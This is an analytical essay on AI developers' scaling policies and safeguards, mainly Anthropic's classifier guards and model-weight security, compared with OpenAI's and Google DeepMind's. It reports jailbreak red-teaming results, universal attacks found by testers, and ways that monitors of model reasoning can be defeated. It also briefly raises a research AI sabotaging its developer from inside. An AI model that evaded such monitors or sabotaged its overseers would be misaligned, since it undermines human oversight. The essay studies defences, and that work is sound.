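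The ASL-3 safeguards Anthropic introduced in May 2025 were narrower than those it had promised in 2023. The 2023 test included cybersecurity, which the new classifiers did not cover. At launch they targeted only biological weapons, although the company was considering other CBRN threats. The 2023 policy also required the experts testing the safeguards to fail. By 2025 Anthropic accepted that some would succeed, as long as success was difficult and the company could repair the gap quickly. This was partly a change of emphasis, since the first policy had also provided for repairs. The policy can be credited with bringing forward at most the part that Anthropic delivered.

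### Making the guards cheaper

Once the guards were in service, they added computing costs to every conversation with a protected model. Anthropic's researchers also found weaknesses in the earlier design. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a replacement that addresses both problems. A small calculation on the main model's internal activity checks every conversation and takes almost no extra compute. When it flags something suspicious, as it did in about 5.5 percent of traffic, a separate classifier evaluates the user's message and the reply together. The final score is 0.55 times the result of the small calculation plus 0.45 times the classifier's.

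From 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, the team ran this system in the background on live traffic for Claude Sonnet 4.5, where it would have refused 0.05 percent of queries. It needed about 3.5 percent as much extra computation as the older pair of guards, and one-fortieth as much as an intermediate design that the researchers used as their baseline.

Cunningham and colleagues compare the new refusal rate with the 0.38 percent in the first paper. This comparison overstates how much the redesign reduced refusals, because their own version of the older design refused only 0.073 percent of traffic. The reduction in compute is much larger and clearer.

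The improvement in robustness is harder to judge. In about 1,736 hours and 198,000 attempts, testers found one serious weakness, meaning an attack that obtained answers to more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model. Testers of the older design had found 13 in 695,000 attempts. At that rate, 198,000 attempts would be expected to yield three or four, with about a 12 percent chance of one or none. The result suggests that robustness improved but does not establish it. Experts outside the contest had also found universal jailbreaks against an intermediate version, using substantial effort and automated tools.

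This work is what one would expect of a company that must run a safeguard and wants it to be cheap. The team finished it before Anthropic removed the threat of delay in February 2026, so it cannot show whether a published goal without that threat would have had the same effect. Anthropic's policy revision that month included a goal that offers a future test, which is to develop a red-teaming method that outdoes the combined contributions of the hundreds of people in its contests.

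### What insiders credit to the policy

In the same announcement, Anthropic said the policy "did incentivize us to develop stronger safeguards". It gave the example of its input and output classifiers, which it said it had developed to comply with the ASL-3 deployment standard. It also said that meeting the whole standard had proved feasible at a reasonable cost to the company.

Karnofsky went further, writing in 2026 that Anthropic would not have made its models as robust to jailbreaks without "something very much like the RSP" (Responsible Scaling Policy). He said researchers prioritized the classifiers largely because the policy pressured them to make models robust.

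Karnofsky gave at least as much credit to how a shared goal had coordinated the other teams, whose work continued after the launch. Engineers had to change the production systems whenever researchers improved the classifiers, and someone had to decide which customers could have exemptions. He expected that robustness would have stayed low without the goal, because so many things had to go right at once.

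A safeguard of this kind can fail even when the research behind it succeeds. A contest for researchers cannot test whether a cloud partner is running the same safeguard, or whether a sales team has secured a generous exemption. Karnofsky advised on many such decisions at Anthropic.

He was much less sure that the goal had deserved the effort. He did not think that helping novices make chemical or biological weapons was among the very worst dangers from AI, though he thought the company had learned skills that would be useful against other kinds of misuse. He also asked whether it was better to be very robust on a few topics than fairly robust on many. Whether the policy caused the work is a separate question from whether the work was a good use of people's time, and his doubt about the second makes his account of the first more credible.

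### Testing the insiders' account

The order of events weakly supports the testimony. The commitment came first, followed by the plan, the prototype and the launch. But Anthropic was already studying how its models might help with biological weapons when it wrote the policy, and that concern could have led to both the policy and the classifiers.

After launching Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic decided to protect its next top model, Claude Opus 4, and released it about three months later. Research on the classifiers had been under way since at least May 2024, a year before that release. If the company had waited until its models showed worrying progress, it would have had about three months for work that took at least twelve. It would then have had to hold back Claude Opus 4, launch it with weaker safeguards, or argue that the model did not need them. The early start was therefore necessary for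 the safeguards to be ready in time. This timing does not show whether the policy caused the early start, and the best evidence on that is what people wrote at the time.

Two documents from before the launch connect the classifiers to the policy. In May 2024 Anthropic described its classifier research as part of the plan for ASL-3. In January 2025 Sharma and colleagues wrote in their paper that they had done the work as part of the company's commitments under the policy. Both documents also predate Karnofsky's campaign to revise the policy, so nobody wrote them to defend that revision. They are still statements by a company that benefits from appearing to keep its promises. Nor do they show that the commitments were the only reason for the work, since jailbreaks are a well-known unsolved problem that researchers have their own reasons to study.

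The design of the classifiers is stronger evidence of the policy's influence. A company that wanted a classifier mainly for commercial reasons would probably have begun with the abuses it sees most often, and would be unlikely to start with a prototype that refused nearly half its traffic. Anthropic's team put robustness first and reduced refusals later. It targeted the rare, extreme misuse that the policy was about, and measured success by hours of red-teaming, the kind of test the policy called for. This suggests that the policy shaped the project, even if Anthropic would have had some project of this kind without it.

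If the threshold means proven danger, the safeguard was at least nine months early. Karnofsky wrote nine months after the launch that Anthropic still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high, despite a large randomised trial. Anthropic described its models as being in a "zone of ambiguity", where they passed most quick tests of biological knowledge but had not been shown to really help a novice build a weapon.

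The classifiers were ready just in time to meet Anthropic's own rule. The rule applied to any model that Anthropic could not clear as safe without them, and Claude Opus 4 was the first such model. Contestants had attacked a near-final version while it was protecting Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so that version existed somewhere between a few weeks and three months before the Opus 4 launch. That was a small margin for a safeguard with known weaknesses, and Anthropic said that its first version would almost certainly not be perfect.

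Not all of the sources' interests favored crediting the policy. Anthropic made its claim while replacing the promise to delay with public goals, and its argument for those goals relied on the old policy having worked as a forcing function. But it did not claim that the policy had succeeded in every area. Karnofsky helped design the original idea and led the revision, so he had reason both to credit the idea and to criticize how it had turned out.

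He began to spend much of his time advising Anthropic in the autumn of 2024, about a year after it adopted the policy and after it had published its plan to expand classifier research. His account of why researchers first took up the problem may therefore rest on what colleagues told him, but he was there for the disputes over exemptions, costs and partners.

The part of his account that he witnessed himself is also the more plausible part. When Anthropic wrote the policy, it already had a classifier and was worried about biological weapons, and it says some rivals have since built similar guards against help with bioweapons. So some version of the research would probably have happened anyway, perhaps later and with less insistence on robustness. It is harder to see why product teams would otherwise have accepted a guard that initially raised the cost of running a model by almost a quarter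 and blocked some paying customers, when no one had shown the product to be dangerous. The policy gave them a reason, because it kept Claude Opus 4 off the market until the guard was working.

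## Did the policy make Anthropic secure its model weights sooner?

Classifier guards can't stop someone who has stolen the weights, so ASL-3 also includes a security standard, which Anthropic activated along with the classifiers when it launched Claude Opus 4. Karnofsky, who credits the policy for the classifiers, says its effect on security was partly a success and partly a failure. Outsiders have much less evidence about security, because Anthropic could invite hundreds of people to attack its classifiers and publish the results, but it cannot safely publish the details of its defences against theft. Anthropic also changed the security standard's scope eight days before activating it.

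### What the standard asked for, and against whom

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025), which took effect less than two months before the launch, committed the company to being "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". The attackers it listed were politically motivated hackers, criminal gangs, terrorist organisations, corporate espionage teams, Anthropic's own employees, and state-sponsored hackers running broad campaigns that did not single out the company.

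The standard did not cover states that target Anthropic specifically, or the non-state groups, about ten by the company's estimate, that have state-level resources and can build new attacks on software flaws nobody else knows about. Anthropic reasoned that a model at this level would not meaningfully increase the harm that attackers this capable could do.

In 2023, Anthropic promised security strong enough that even states could steal its model weights only at significant expense. By May 2024 it had weakened this commitment and was describing its plans as a defence against non-state actors. In October 2024 it also replaced its detailed list of required measures with a general goal and some criteria for showing that it had met that goal. Anthropic wanted to be able to adapt its safeguards as it learned more, which is reasonable because attacks change quickly. But outsiders can check a list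 of measures more easily than they can check whether a company is "highly protected".

To meet the policy's criteria, Anthropic had to work out who might steal the weights and how, follow recognised security frameworks, plan audits, and document how the weights would be protected on other companies' computers. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then decided whether the evidence was good enough and told the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust before going ahead.

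Anthropic named *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the research organisation RAND that has influenced many companies' policies, among the guidance it meant to follow. RAND's researchers grade security by the strength of the attackers it can withstand. Chris Painter (2025), METR's policy director, explained the scale to a security conference in *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security*. The lower levels correspond to ordinary commercial practice. SL3 security is strong enough to deter hacking groups without state backing, which is roughly what ASL-3 aims for. Higher levels are meant to deter states, and experts disagree about whether a company can do this, or for how long.

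RAND judged that the top level of its security scale, SL5, is "currently not possible", and that reaching it would probably take help from the national security community. Karnofsky similarly wrote in 2026 that, for the near future, a company could not develop AI quickly while taking the measures needed to stop the best-resourced states if they made stealing its weights a priority. Any effect of the policy on weight security has therefore been limited to the middle of RAND's scale.

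Missing the security standard carried a larger penalty than missing the deployment standard. Without its classifiers, Anthropic could not release a model above the threshold, but it could keep training new ones. If it missed the security standard, it also had to pause training on any model at least as capable as the one that had triggered the requirement. If it could find no adequate stopgap, it had to delete the weights. Anthropic thought it would rarely have to delete them, because it could move them to an isolated network while it finished the security work.

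The policy also set an earlier target. Anthropic aimed to meet the ASL-3 security standard, or be close to meeting it, by the time a model could do a wide range of software engineering tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. This gave the security team a reason to start before anyone had determined whether a model could help make a weapon.

### How the main measures work

In its May 2025 report on ASL-3, Anthropic identified six routes to the model weights. An attacker might take over an employee's laptop, tamper with software the company relies on, or break into an office. They might also attack its cloud services, turn limited access into broader access, or smuggle the data out. Anthropic said it had added more than 100 new security controls to reduce these risks, and described a few in detail.

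The most unusual control, which Anthropic calls egress bandwidth control, limits how fast data can leave the secure environments that hold the weights. It works because a large model's weights take up far more space than the text the model sends to users.

Suppose, for illustration, that a set of weights takes up one terabyte and an attacker who has broken in can send out one gigabyte per second. The theft takes about 17 minutes and may be over before anyone has looked into the first alarm. If the company limits outbound traffic to one megabyte per second, the same theft takes more than 11 days. A real thief could compress the weights, but even at half the size the transfer would take nearly six days. The limit gives the company time to notice the unusual traffic and block it, though it does not stop the theft by itself.

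At launch Anthropic called these limits preliminary, so the barrier was unfinished when the standard took effect. It expected the limits to become tight enough "over time" to make theft very difficult, even for someone who had already broken deep into its systems. Anthropic called the work a "forcing function" in its own right, since setting limits on outbound data required finding out where data was leaving the company and why. This had improved its ability to detect and respond to attacks. Anthropic also saw the limits as preparation in case it might have to keep weights on networks with no outside connection.

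The second measure is two-party control. An employee who needs access to the weights has to log in with a physical security key, give a reason, and get a second person's approval at the time of the request. The access expires automatically. Taking over one employee's account should not be enough for a hacker to reach the weights.

Anthropic discussed two-party control in its July 2023 post *Frontier Model Security*, two months before its first Responsible Scaling Policy. Its ASL-3 report later referred readers to that discussion. The policy may still have affected when and how thoroughly the company introduced two-party control. In May 2024 Anthropic said it was concentrating on requiring several people to authorise access because it regarded the compromise of an insider's device as its highest risk. It added that its engineers and researchers had welcomed the change because they already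 reviewed one another's work.

Anthropic also allowed only approved programs to run on employees' computers (allowlisting). Together with monitoring software, this blocks less sophisticated malware. For code repositories that contain weights or security systems, the company required cryptographic signatures on all changes and extra reviews of some. It used Claude to help with routine reviews so that engineers would wait less.

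Companies in other industries use most of these controls, as Anthropic has said. It described only the outbound limits as more unusual and experimental. A fast-growing company with valuable secrets would probably have adopted the standard controls at some point even without the policy.

In October 2024, Anthropic published a list of planned ASL-3 security controls and said many were already in place. The list included two-person approval, software allowlisting, fake model weights to lure intruders, and regular sweeps of its offices for listening devices. It did not include limits on outbound data, which were the first measure the company described seven months later. Anthropic was deliberately vague about some details in 2024, so it may already have been working on these limits. But its publications suggest that it added them late, while preparing for a model that might need ASL-3.

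### Staff and audits

In May 2024 Anthropic reported that around 8 percent of its employees were working on security-adjacent areas, after what it called a surge of effort to prepare for a wide variety of non-state attackers. It said the policy's threat models and security targets had been especially valuable in helping the security team set priorities and motivate the changes. But it expected further growth because its models would become "more economically valuable to attackers", which would have been true without a policy.

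A year later the share was smaller. Anthropic now estimated in its policy that meeting the ASL-3 security standard would require roughly 5 to 10 percent of employees to work on security or closely related tasks. In its ASL-3 report, it put the actual share at 5.2 percent and said that this fulfilled its commitment. Anthropic may have counted slightly differently in the two years, since it referred to "areas" in one and "roles" in the other. If it counted the same way and the whole company grew by more than about 54 percent in between, it had more security staff in 2025 than in 2024 despite the smaller share.

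The 5.2 percent figure is weak evidence either way. It puts Anthropic just inside the range it had set itself, but doesn't show how many security staff the company would have hired without the policy. Share of headcount is also a poor measure of security, because a company can reach its target by hiring slowly elsewhere.

The audit criterion was also easy to meet as written, because Anthropic only had to "develop plans" to audit its security program and report the findings to management. Anthropic expected the audits to include independent checks of its threat models, sampling to test whether controls worked in practice, and attacks by well-known experts. By May 2025 outside auditors had reviewed its initial design for the ASL-3 controls and suggested important improvements. The company also held several general security certifications, some of which require audits, and was paying outside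 specialists to try to break in.

None of this is a published outside assessment of whether the finished controls would stop a thief. Anthropic's own leadership gave the assurance that the standard was met. The company's list of remaining work included "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls", so some controls still had gaps at launch. Such gaps are normal for a new security program, and Anthropic deserves credit for disclosing them.

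### The change to the insider rule

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) made the change and took effect on 14 May. Anthropic described it as a minor revision that amended a footnote. Both versions listed the company's employees among the attackers the standard covered, with exceptions defined in the footnote.

In the old footnote, Anthropic promised controls against "most insider risk" and left out only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning very capable employees working for a foreign government. In the new one, it promised controls against "basic insider risk" and left out all sophisticated or state-compromised insiders.

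| Type of employee | Version 2.1 | Version 2.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Has no access to systems that process weights and cannot request it | Covered | Covered |
| Has such access, or can request it temporarily, and acts alone | Covered, as part of "most insider risk" | Not covered |
| Works for a foreign state | Not covered if highly sophisticated | Not covered |

The last row changed less than it seems, because version 2.1 had already excluded state programs that target Anthropic through "insider compromise". The promise shrank in the middle row. Anthropic's new definition of a "sophisticated" insider depends on access, not skill. Under it, a careless engineer who can request an hour's access to the right servers counts as sophisticated, while a skilled hacker in the sales department counts as a basic insider.

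Anthropic gave its reasons in the policy's changelog. For chemical and biological weapons, it worried about large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and thought a universal jailbreak was more likely than a theft to cause this. The few employees who could steal the weights therefore made little difference to the risk. The ASL-3 security standard also applied to models that could fully automate the work of a junior AI researcher. For those models, Anthropic said the danger was that the AI itself would sabotage the company from inside, which it could do without anyone stealing the weights.

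Critics objected as soon as Anthropic activated ASL-3. The day after the launch, one wrote that Anthropic had weakened its security requirements at the last minute so that it could meet them. Anthropic had not explained what counted as a system that processes model weights. If the phrase included every system that let staff work directly with the weights, a large share of technical employees might be "sophisticated insiders". The same critic doubted that a company could protect itself well against organised criminals without also protecting itself against insiders, because criminals often get in by hacking an employee and using that person's access.

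Two-party control partly answers this last objection. A hijacked account would still need a second person's approval, and criminals remained on the list of attackers that Anthropic had to stop. The control does less against an employee who has a legitimate reason for access, gets approval and then copies the weights. The main remaining barrier may then be the outbound limits, which were still preliminary.

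The critic also disputed Anthropic's view of the risk. Thieves might take the weights for commercial reasons, and the model might then spread widely without safeguards. Anthropic's argument is strongest if a thief keeps the model private. Stealing a model that could automate research might let a less careful developer speed up its own work. The ASL-3 standard would also have to be enough for every model up to the next research threshold, which Anthropic set at the point where AI could roughly double the pace of progress.

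The critic seems to have the better argument on this second point. Anthropic's answer addresses the danger of a research AI turning against the company, but not what a rival might do with a stolen one. The disagreement mattered less for Claude Opus 4, since the critic did not think weaker security for that model was a big deal for the time being. The critic also judged other companies' security commitments to be worse.

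The timing raised the question of whether Anthropic had been breaking its own rule, which required it to apply ASL-3 security as soon as it could not rule out that a model needed it. The critic asked why Anthropic changed the standard if its defences already met the old one when it reached that conclusion about Claude Opus 4. Anthropic might, innocently, have met the old standard with temporary measures that were too costly to keep up, or a late review might have found a weakness that the company covered with a temporary fix. Outsiders cannot tell whether either happened.

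Anthropic published the change before it applied, along with its reasons and a marked-up copy of the text, which allowed a reader to spot it within days. The complaint that it acted "quietly" is therefore only partly fair. Anthropic was less candid in calling the change a minor revision, since the new exception might cover many people.

### Weights on other companies' computers

Later in 2025, a critic argued in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* that Anthropic's model weights can be no safer than the cloud companies that host them. Anthropic had promised to withstand corporate espionage teams, which the critic took to include teams at the hosting companies, some of which compete with Anthropic. The critic thought Anthropic would probably not withstand such a team and was therefore probably breaking its policy.

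Anthropic had anticipated some of the problem and required partners to match its own protections, including approval by several people, audit logs and safeguards against insiders. But a partner's senior staff may be able to get around the partner's own rules, and Anthropic is less able to check on them than on its own employees.

An Anthropic employee replied that this threat fell outside the policy's scope and cited the May change. The critic answered that everyone they had asked took "insiders" to mean people who work at Anthropic. Version 2.2 supports the critic here. Anthropic attached the footnote defining sophisticated insiders to the words "internal employees", which a reader would not naturally take to include Amazon or Google staff.

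Another Anthropic employee answered more carefully. They believed the company was highly protected against everyone on its list, including partners' employees who could physically reach the machines but had no authorised access to the weights. However, they said that the decision was not theirs and that they did not know every detail of how Anthropic had vetted its partners. The critic accepted that someone can be authorised to use weights but not to copy them elsewhere, so copying them would still be a breach. But the critic still counted hundreds of people outside Anthropic, or perhaps only tens, with both the opportunity and a motive to take the weights.

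Anthropic certainly narrowed the standard, and it probably met the narrower version for its own offices and staff. Whether it met that version on its partners' computers is still in dispute. Anthropic probably could not have met version 2.1 as most readers would have understood it, and the best evidence for this comes from Karnofsky.

### What the policy changed

Karnofsky wrote in 2026 that the policy had "galvanized a concerted effort" on security across Anthropic. He was pleased that it had led the company to build up its security staff and capacity more aggressively. It had also led the company to concentrate more on protecting the weights and "certainly" to work harder on outbound limits, and he had mixed feelings about both. He thought the outbound limits had been a pretty good bet, though a debatable one. He was no longer sure that the weights were the most important thing to secure,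 and he worried that the focus on them had drawn attention away from more general security.

Karnofsky described a confusion that would have undermined any deadline. Some believed that ASL-3 meant stopping even skilled technical employees with authorised access from stealing the weights, which he thought would have been unrealistic in the time the company turned out to have. Others believed that the company was not trying to stop such people, a lower standard that he thought Anthropic probably met "even without things like egress bandwidth controls".

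The outbound limits are the measure that looks most like a product of the policy. They are unusual, they mainly protect weights, and Anthropic published its account of them only as ASL-3 approached. But if Karnofsky is right, the standard that Anthropic finally adopted did not require them, which complicates the claim that the policy brought protections forward. The work on the limits may have come partly from people aiming at a harder target that the company then removed from the policy. A vague goal can produce extra effort in this way, but it also leaves nobody sure when the job is done.

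Painter provides some support from outside Anthropic. He said in February 2025 that he had seen these policies bring hiring, attention and resources to security that he did not think companies would otherwise have provided. He said managers tend to see security as worthwhile but optional until a commitment makes them realise that inadequate security could delay the next model. He did not name the companies or say how many people they had hired. METR advises companies on writing such policies, so Painter too has reason to think well of them.

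He had also heard the objection from companies. As they approached their thresholds, more of them asked whether they could afford the security their policies required. Someone at a small developer told him that its whole team of about 30 might have to stop research to put the measures in place. At a company like that, a commitment might not bring any security work forward, because the founders would have a strong reason to write a weaker one. Anthropic was large enough to build up a security team while its researchers continued their work.

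When Anthropic argued in 2026 that its policy had led it to build stronger safeguards, it used the classifiers as its example. This fits Karnofsky's view that the record on security is more mixed. Two-party control came from a plan that was older than the policy, and software allowlisting is common practice elsewhere. A company would want to protect model weights anyway because they are valuable, and Anthropic had also made security pledges to the White House in 2023. The policy's clearest contributions are a larger security effort by the spring of 2024 and an earlier start on outbound limits. Neither Anthropic nor Karnofsky has estimated how many months sooner any of this happened.

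### Weight security in 2026

The February 2026 revision removed the promise to pause but kept the ASL-3 security controls. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, Anthropic committed to keep at least its ASL-3 protections for models that reach its chemical and biological weapons thresholds, whatever its competitors do. These protections include security controls and classifier guards. For models that can automate AI research, the older policy required ASL-3 security, while the new one promises to pursue the relevant goals on the company's safety roadmap.

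Karnofsky's judgement that Anthropic probably meets the lower reading of ASL-3 dates from the same month. He also wrote that the company still needed many small improvements to its general security. Anthropic has since revised its policy four times, changing who can check its work. Since April, the Long-Term Benefit Trust has been able to request an outside review of the company's Risk Reports, in which Anthropic assesses the dangers of its models and its protections against them. The Trust also approves the reviewers.

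Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, no longer requires the company to show full Risk Reports to all staff with regular clearance. Anthropic must instead show them to at least 200 employees, and mark in the public version where it has removed material. The critic of the May 2025 change had pointed out that employees who know about security are well placed to judge it, because they can ask themselves how easily they could steal the weights. Fewer of these employees may now see the full reports. Anthropic published its latest Risk Report on 14 August 2026, covering the period up to 15 July.

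## Did OpenAI and Google DeepMind build protections ahead of their thresholds?

Most of the evidence about Anthropic comes from Anthropic itself. OpenAI and Google DeepMind were worried about the same weapons over the same years, under less binding policies, so their safeguards give some idea of what a company builds under a weaker commitment. OpenAI is the more useful comparison because it declared two thresholds, one in biology and chemistry in July 2025 and one in cybersecurity in February 2026. Google DeepMind is useful mainly for contrasting how companies write these policies.

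### What each company had tied to its threshold

OpenAI's April 2025 framework calls its first serious threshold "High". In biology and chemistry, a model reaches it by giving a novice (anyone with a basic technical background in a relevant field) meaningful help to create a known threat, beyond what the novice could have done with the tools available in 2021. Before releasing such a model to the public, OpenAI must have safeguards against misuse and security controls that meet its "High" standard.

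OpenAI largely decides for itself what meets that standard, because its own advisory group and leadership judge whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. The company has to argue that users cannot get the dangerous help out of the model, that it would catch them in time if they did, or that it has given access only to people it can trust. It listed measures that might support each argument, such as refusal training, monitors and identity checks, but said not to treat the list as a checklist.

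The old "medium" ceiling, which OpenAI still applied when it released o3-mini, sounded stricter. OpenAI had been checking models against it by rerunning its capability tests with safeguards in place, a method it called flawed in 2025. A model trained to refuse will do badly on such a test even if a simple jailbreak would restore the ability. The new method is therefore more sensible, but it gave up a fixed limit. The critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* makes both points, calling the revision clearly better than the old version but not much of a commitment, since OpenAI had not said how sure it must be that a safeguard works.

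Google DeepMind's 2024 framework left the company more leeway. It did not match protections to capability levels, though the company intended to do so later, and if protections were late, the company could add "protocols" instead of stopping. Its example, which Karnofsky quoted in his Carnegie Endowment primer, was a more precise set of early-warning tests. Closer testing can show that a model is still short of the danger level, which is a good reason to carry on. But this option also allowed Google DeepMind to respond to late protections without building a safeguard.

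| | Anthropic, May 2025 | OpenAI, April 2025 | Google DeepMind, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protection against misuse | Robust to persistent attempts to misuse the dangerous ability | Enough to "sufficiently minimize" the risk | Chosen case by case |
| Protection of the weights | Highly protected against a list of attackers | A list of security practices | Chosen case by case |
| If protections are late | No launch, and a pause in training if security is missing | No launch, though a rival's unprotected release may lower the standard | Stop, or add protocols such as closer testing |

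### OpenAI's monitors before "High"

OpenAI released the reasoning models o3 and o4-mini in April 2025. Its Safety Advisory Group found that neither had reached "High" in any area, so the framework did not require OpenAI to write a formal report on their safeguards. OpenAI still launched them with a new monitor for biological and chemical risk, a separate model that reasons about what the main model has written and can block the reply. OpenAI already used a similar monitor in its image generator.

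To test the monitor, OpenAI simulated its response to 309 unsafe conversations that red-teamers had flagged in about a thousand hours of work. The monitor caught all but four, or 98.7 percent. Because the blocking was simulated, the red-teamers could not try something else after being blocked, as a real attacker would. OpenAI acknowledged this and said it relied on human monitoring to deal with such attackers.

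In the same document, OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats, that it expected them to cross the threshold soon, and that it was "intensifying our investments in safeguards" in preparation. This is self-reported, but OpenAI wrote it before the threshold was declared and directly linked its spending to the threshold. OpenAI had also just promised to prepare in this way in its revised framework.

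OpenAI repeated the forecast on 18 June in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025). It said early versions of its safeguards were already running on o3 and other models below the threshold, which had helped it improve the monitors and sort out problems in human review. Axios reported in *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025) that OpenAI thought protections at this level would need "near perfection".

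A month later, on 17 July, OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent, which can browse websites, run code and carry out long tasks for a user, and treated it as having reached the "High" threshold in biology and chemistry. In the *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), the company said it had no definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice to cause severe biological harm. It applied the classification anyway because each recent model had been only slightly more capable than the last, and several small gains from just below the threshold could add up to crossing it. Testers from SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, gave the system ten very hard questions that depended on searching the scientific literature. It answered four correctly, while o3 averaged 1.5. On tasks that did not depend on gathering sources, it performed at about o3's level.

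OpenAI wrote that the safeguards built on "more than a year of efforts" in biology and chemistry, so that work began in mid-2024 or earlier. Anthropic was researching its stronger classifiers by May 2024, so by their own accounts the two companies started at about the same time. But OpenAI's phrase is less specific, because it may also cover studying threats and testing models. The earliest firm date for one of its text monitors is the o3 launch, three months before the "High" designation.

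### The safeguards on launch day

Like Anthropic, OpenAI based its design on a written classification of biological information. It first worked with outside experts to identify how someone might turn a known respiratory virus into a weapon and which steps they could not skip. It then sorted possible replies into three groups. The first was weapons-related help with almost no legitimate use, such as evading DNA suppliers' checks on orders. The second was practical help with growing or modifying self-replicating biological agents, which vaccine researchers might also want. The third was general scientific explanation. OpenAI trained the model to refuse the first kind and to avoid actionable detail on the second.

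Two monitors checked all ChatGPT agent traffic, including users' messages, the system's calls to outside tools, and its final replies. A small, fast classifier flagged content about biology. For flagged content, a slower reasoning model determined which group the reply belonged to and whether the user could see it.

The fast classifier caught 96 percent of biology content on a sample resembling ordinary traffic. The reasoning monitor caught 84 percent of the dangerous replies in a harder set, which OpenAI had filled with borderline cases and jailbreaks that had gotten past an earlier version. About 35 percent of the replies it flagged in that set were acceptable. OpenAI chose to set the monitors to catch more, even though this meant blocking some harmless work.

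A rough calculation shows why OpenAI used several layers. On difficult prompts written by biologists, the trained model gave an unsafe reply about 12 percent of the time. The two monitors together would catch 0.96 × 0.84, or about 81 percent, of those replies. If the layers failed independently, about 2.3 percent of the prompts would produce a dangerous answer that reached the user. The true figure could be higher, because the three results come from different test sets and because a jailbreak that confuses the main model may well confuse a monitor that is also a language model. A recall of 84 percent is short of "near perfection", but OpenAI did not claim that the monitors were enough by themselves.

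OpenAI expected an attacker to need weeks or months of persistent questioning, which would give it time to notice. Automated systems and human reviewers, with help from biological threat experts, looked for such users and banned them, and OpenAI said it might report extreme cases to the police. To test this process, it ran two days of red-teamers' traffic through it. Every active tester was queued for human review, and staff banned their accounts. This is a useful check, but red-teamers who ask about biological weapons all day are easier to spot than a careful attacker with several accounts.

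OpenAI launched before it had finished one planned safeguard, a programme to give vetted biologists a less restricted version. This made the launch more restrictive for scientists but no less safe.

### What testers found

OpenAI invited 16 experienced red-teamers with relevant doctorates to attack an early version of the system. Of their 179 submissions, 16 exceeded OpenAI's internal limits for biological risk. The company fixed the problems or decided on review that the content was allowed.

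OpenAI gave the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, more help by showing it the written rules behind the monitors and the monitors' reasoning, neither of which is public. Over four rounds of testing, the institute found seven universal attacks that also worked on early versions of ChatGPT agent. OpenAI patched all seven before launch and said it would send the institute the updated system for further testing. The institute had apparently not yet confirmed the fixes at launch.

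FAR.AI, a research organisation that tests AI safeguards, spent 40 hours over two weeks testing ChatGPT agent and found three partial weaknesses, each of which let an attacker past some of the layers of protection. It warned that the system relied heavily on monitoring the model's reasoning and tool use, so an attacker who defeated that monitoring could do a lot of damage. It also found ChatGPT agent more resistant to biological jailbreaks than other models it had tested in a comparable way.

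OpenAI also ran an experiment with people who had technical training but no background in biology. They took hour-long written quizzes on two biological agents, once with search engines and other resources and once with ChatGPT agent added. On the quiz about one biological agent, the average score was 44.7 percent without ChatGPT agent and 50.5 percent with it. On the other quiz, the averages were 37.8 percent without it and 36.9 percent with it. OpenAI designed the study to detect a large average gain, of at least 0.6 standard deviations. The results are evidence against a gain that large, but they don't rule out a moderate one. An hour-long quiz also provides little evidence about the months of persistence that OpenAI considered the main danger.

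The evidence on security was much thinner. The framework required "High" security controls for such a model, and OpenAI wrote that it used access controls, hardened infrastructure, limits on outgoing data and monitoring. It had listed the same measures in June. As a critic pointed out in *ChatGPT Agent*, OpenAI did not say whether these measures met its own standard. The critic added that the standard is so vague that outsiders could hardly have disproved a claim to meet it. The standard lists good practices, such as strong authentication, approval by several people for changes to critical systems, and regular outside audits. Unlike Anthropic's, it does not specify what kinds of thieves the controls must stop.

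### The cyber threshold of February 2026

The same framework covers cybersecurity, where a model reaches "High" if it removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for instance by carrying out whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets without human help, or by automatically finding and exploiting useful software flaws. OpenAI must then have the same two protections as in biology. Before using the model on a large scale inside the company, it must also have safeguards against the model itself acting harmfully.

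OpenAI had reason to expect its models to reach this threshold. In its *GPT‑5.1‑Codex‑Max System Card*, it described that coding model as very capable in cybersecurity but below "High", and said it expected abilities to keep growing fast. It made the same judgement about its coding model GPT-5.2-Codex in the *Addendum to GPT‑5.2 System Card*. On 5 February 2026 it launched GPT-5.3-Codex and treated it as "High", again without definitive evidence, this time saying that it could not rule out that the model had reached the threshold.

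When OpenAI launched the first model to reach its cyber threshold, the company's protections included refusal training, automated monitoring, restricted access to the most advanced abilities, and enforcement that drew on intelligence about known attackers, Fortune (2026) reported. Some of this was well established, since OpenAI had told users ten months earlier, in April 2025, that it was tracking and disrupting high-priority cyber attackers. The access programme was new, and *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) announced it as a pilot on the day of the launch. In biology, OpenAI had been running early versions of its monitors for three months when it declared "High".

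The cyber safeguards also had a more modest purpose. In biology, OpenAI meant to block dangerous help outright. In cybersecurity, it aimed to "impede and disrupt" attackers while making the same abilities as available as possible to defenders. The difference is reasonable, because fixing a flaw takes much the same information as exploiting it, and most people who ask are doing legitimate work. Refusing them all would do harm and lose customers. But OpenAI applied the same label and general requirement in both areas and ended up with quite different protection. The framework required safeguards by launch day but left staff to decide how strong they had to be.

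OpenAI also had no clear deadline for building safeguards against misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend). The critic of the ChatGPT agent launch noted that OpenAI had said nothing about misalignment, and found the conditions that would trigger those safeguards ambiguous.

### Did the tighter policy go with earlier or stronger safeguards?

Anthropic's stricter promise did not clearly lead to earlier safeguards. In April 2025, about five weeks before Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4, OpenAI had a monitor in public use that could block replies about biological weapons. Anthropic's safeguards were nearly finished by then, and it deployed its full set of protections eight weeks before OpenAI did. These dates largely follow the companies' release schedules. Each company had its safeguards ready for the first model it could not confidently place below its threshold.

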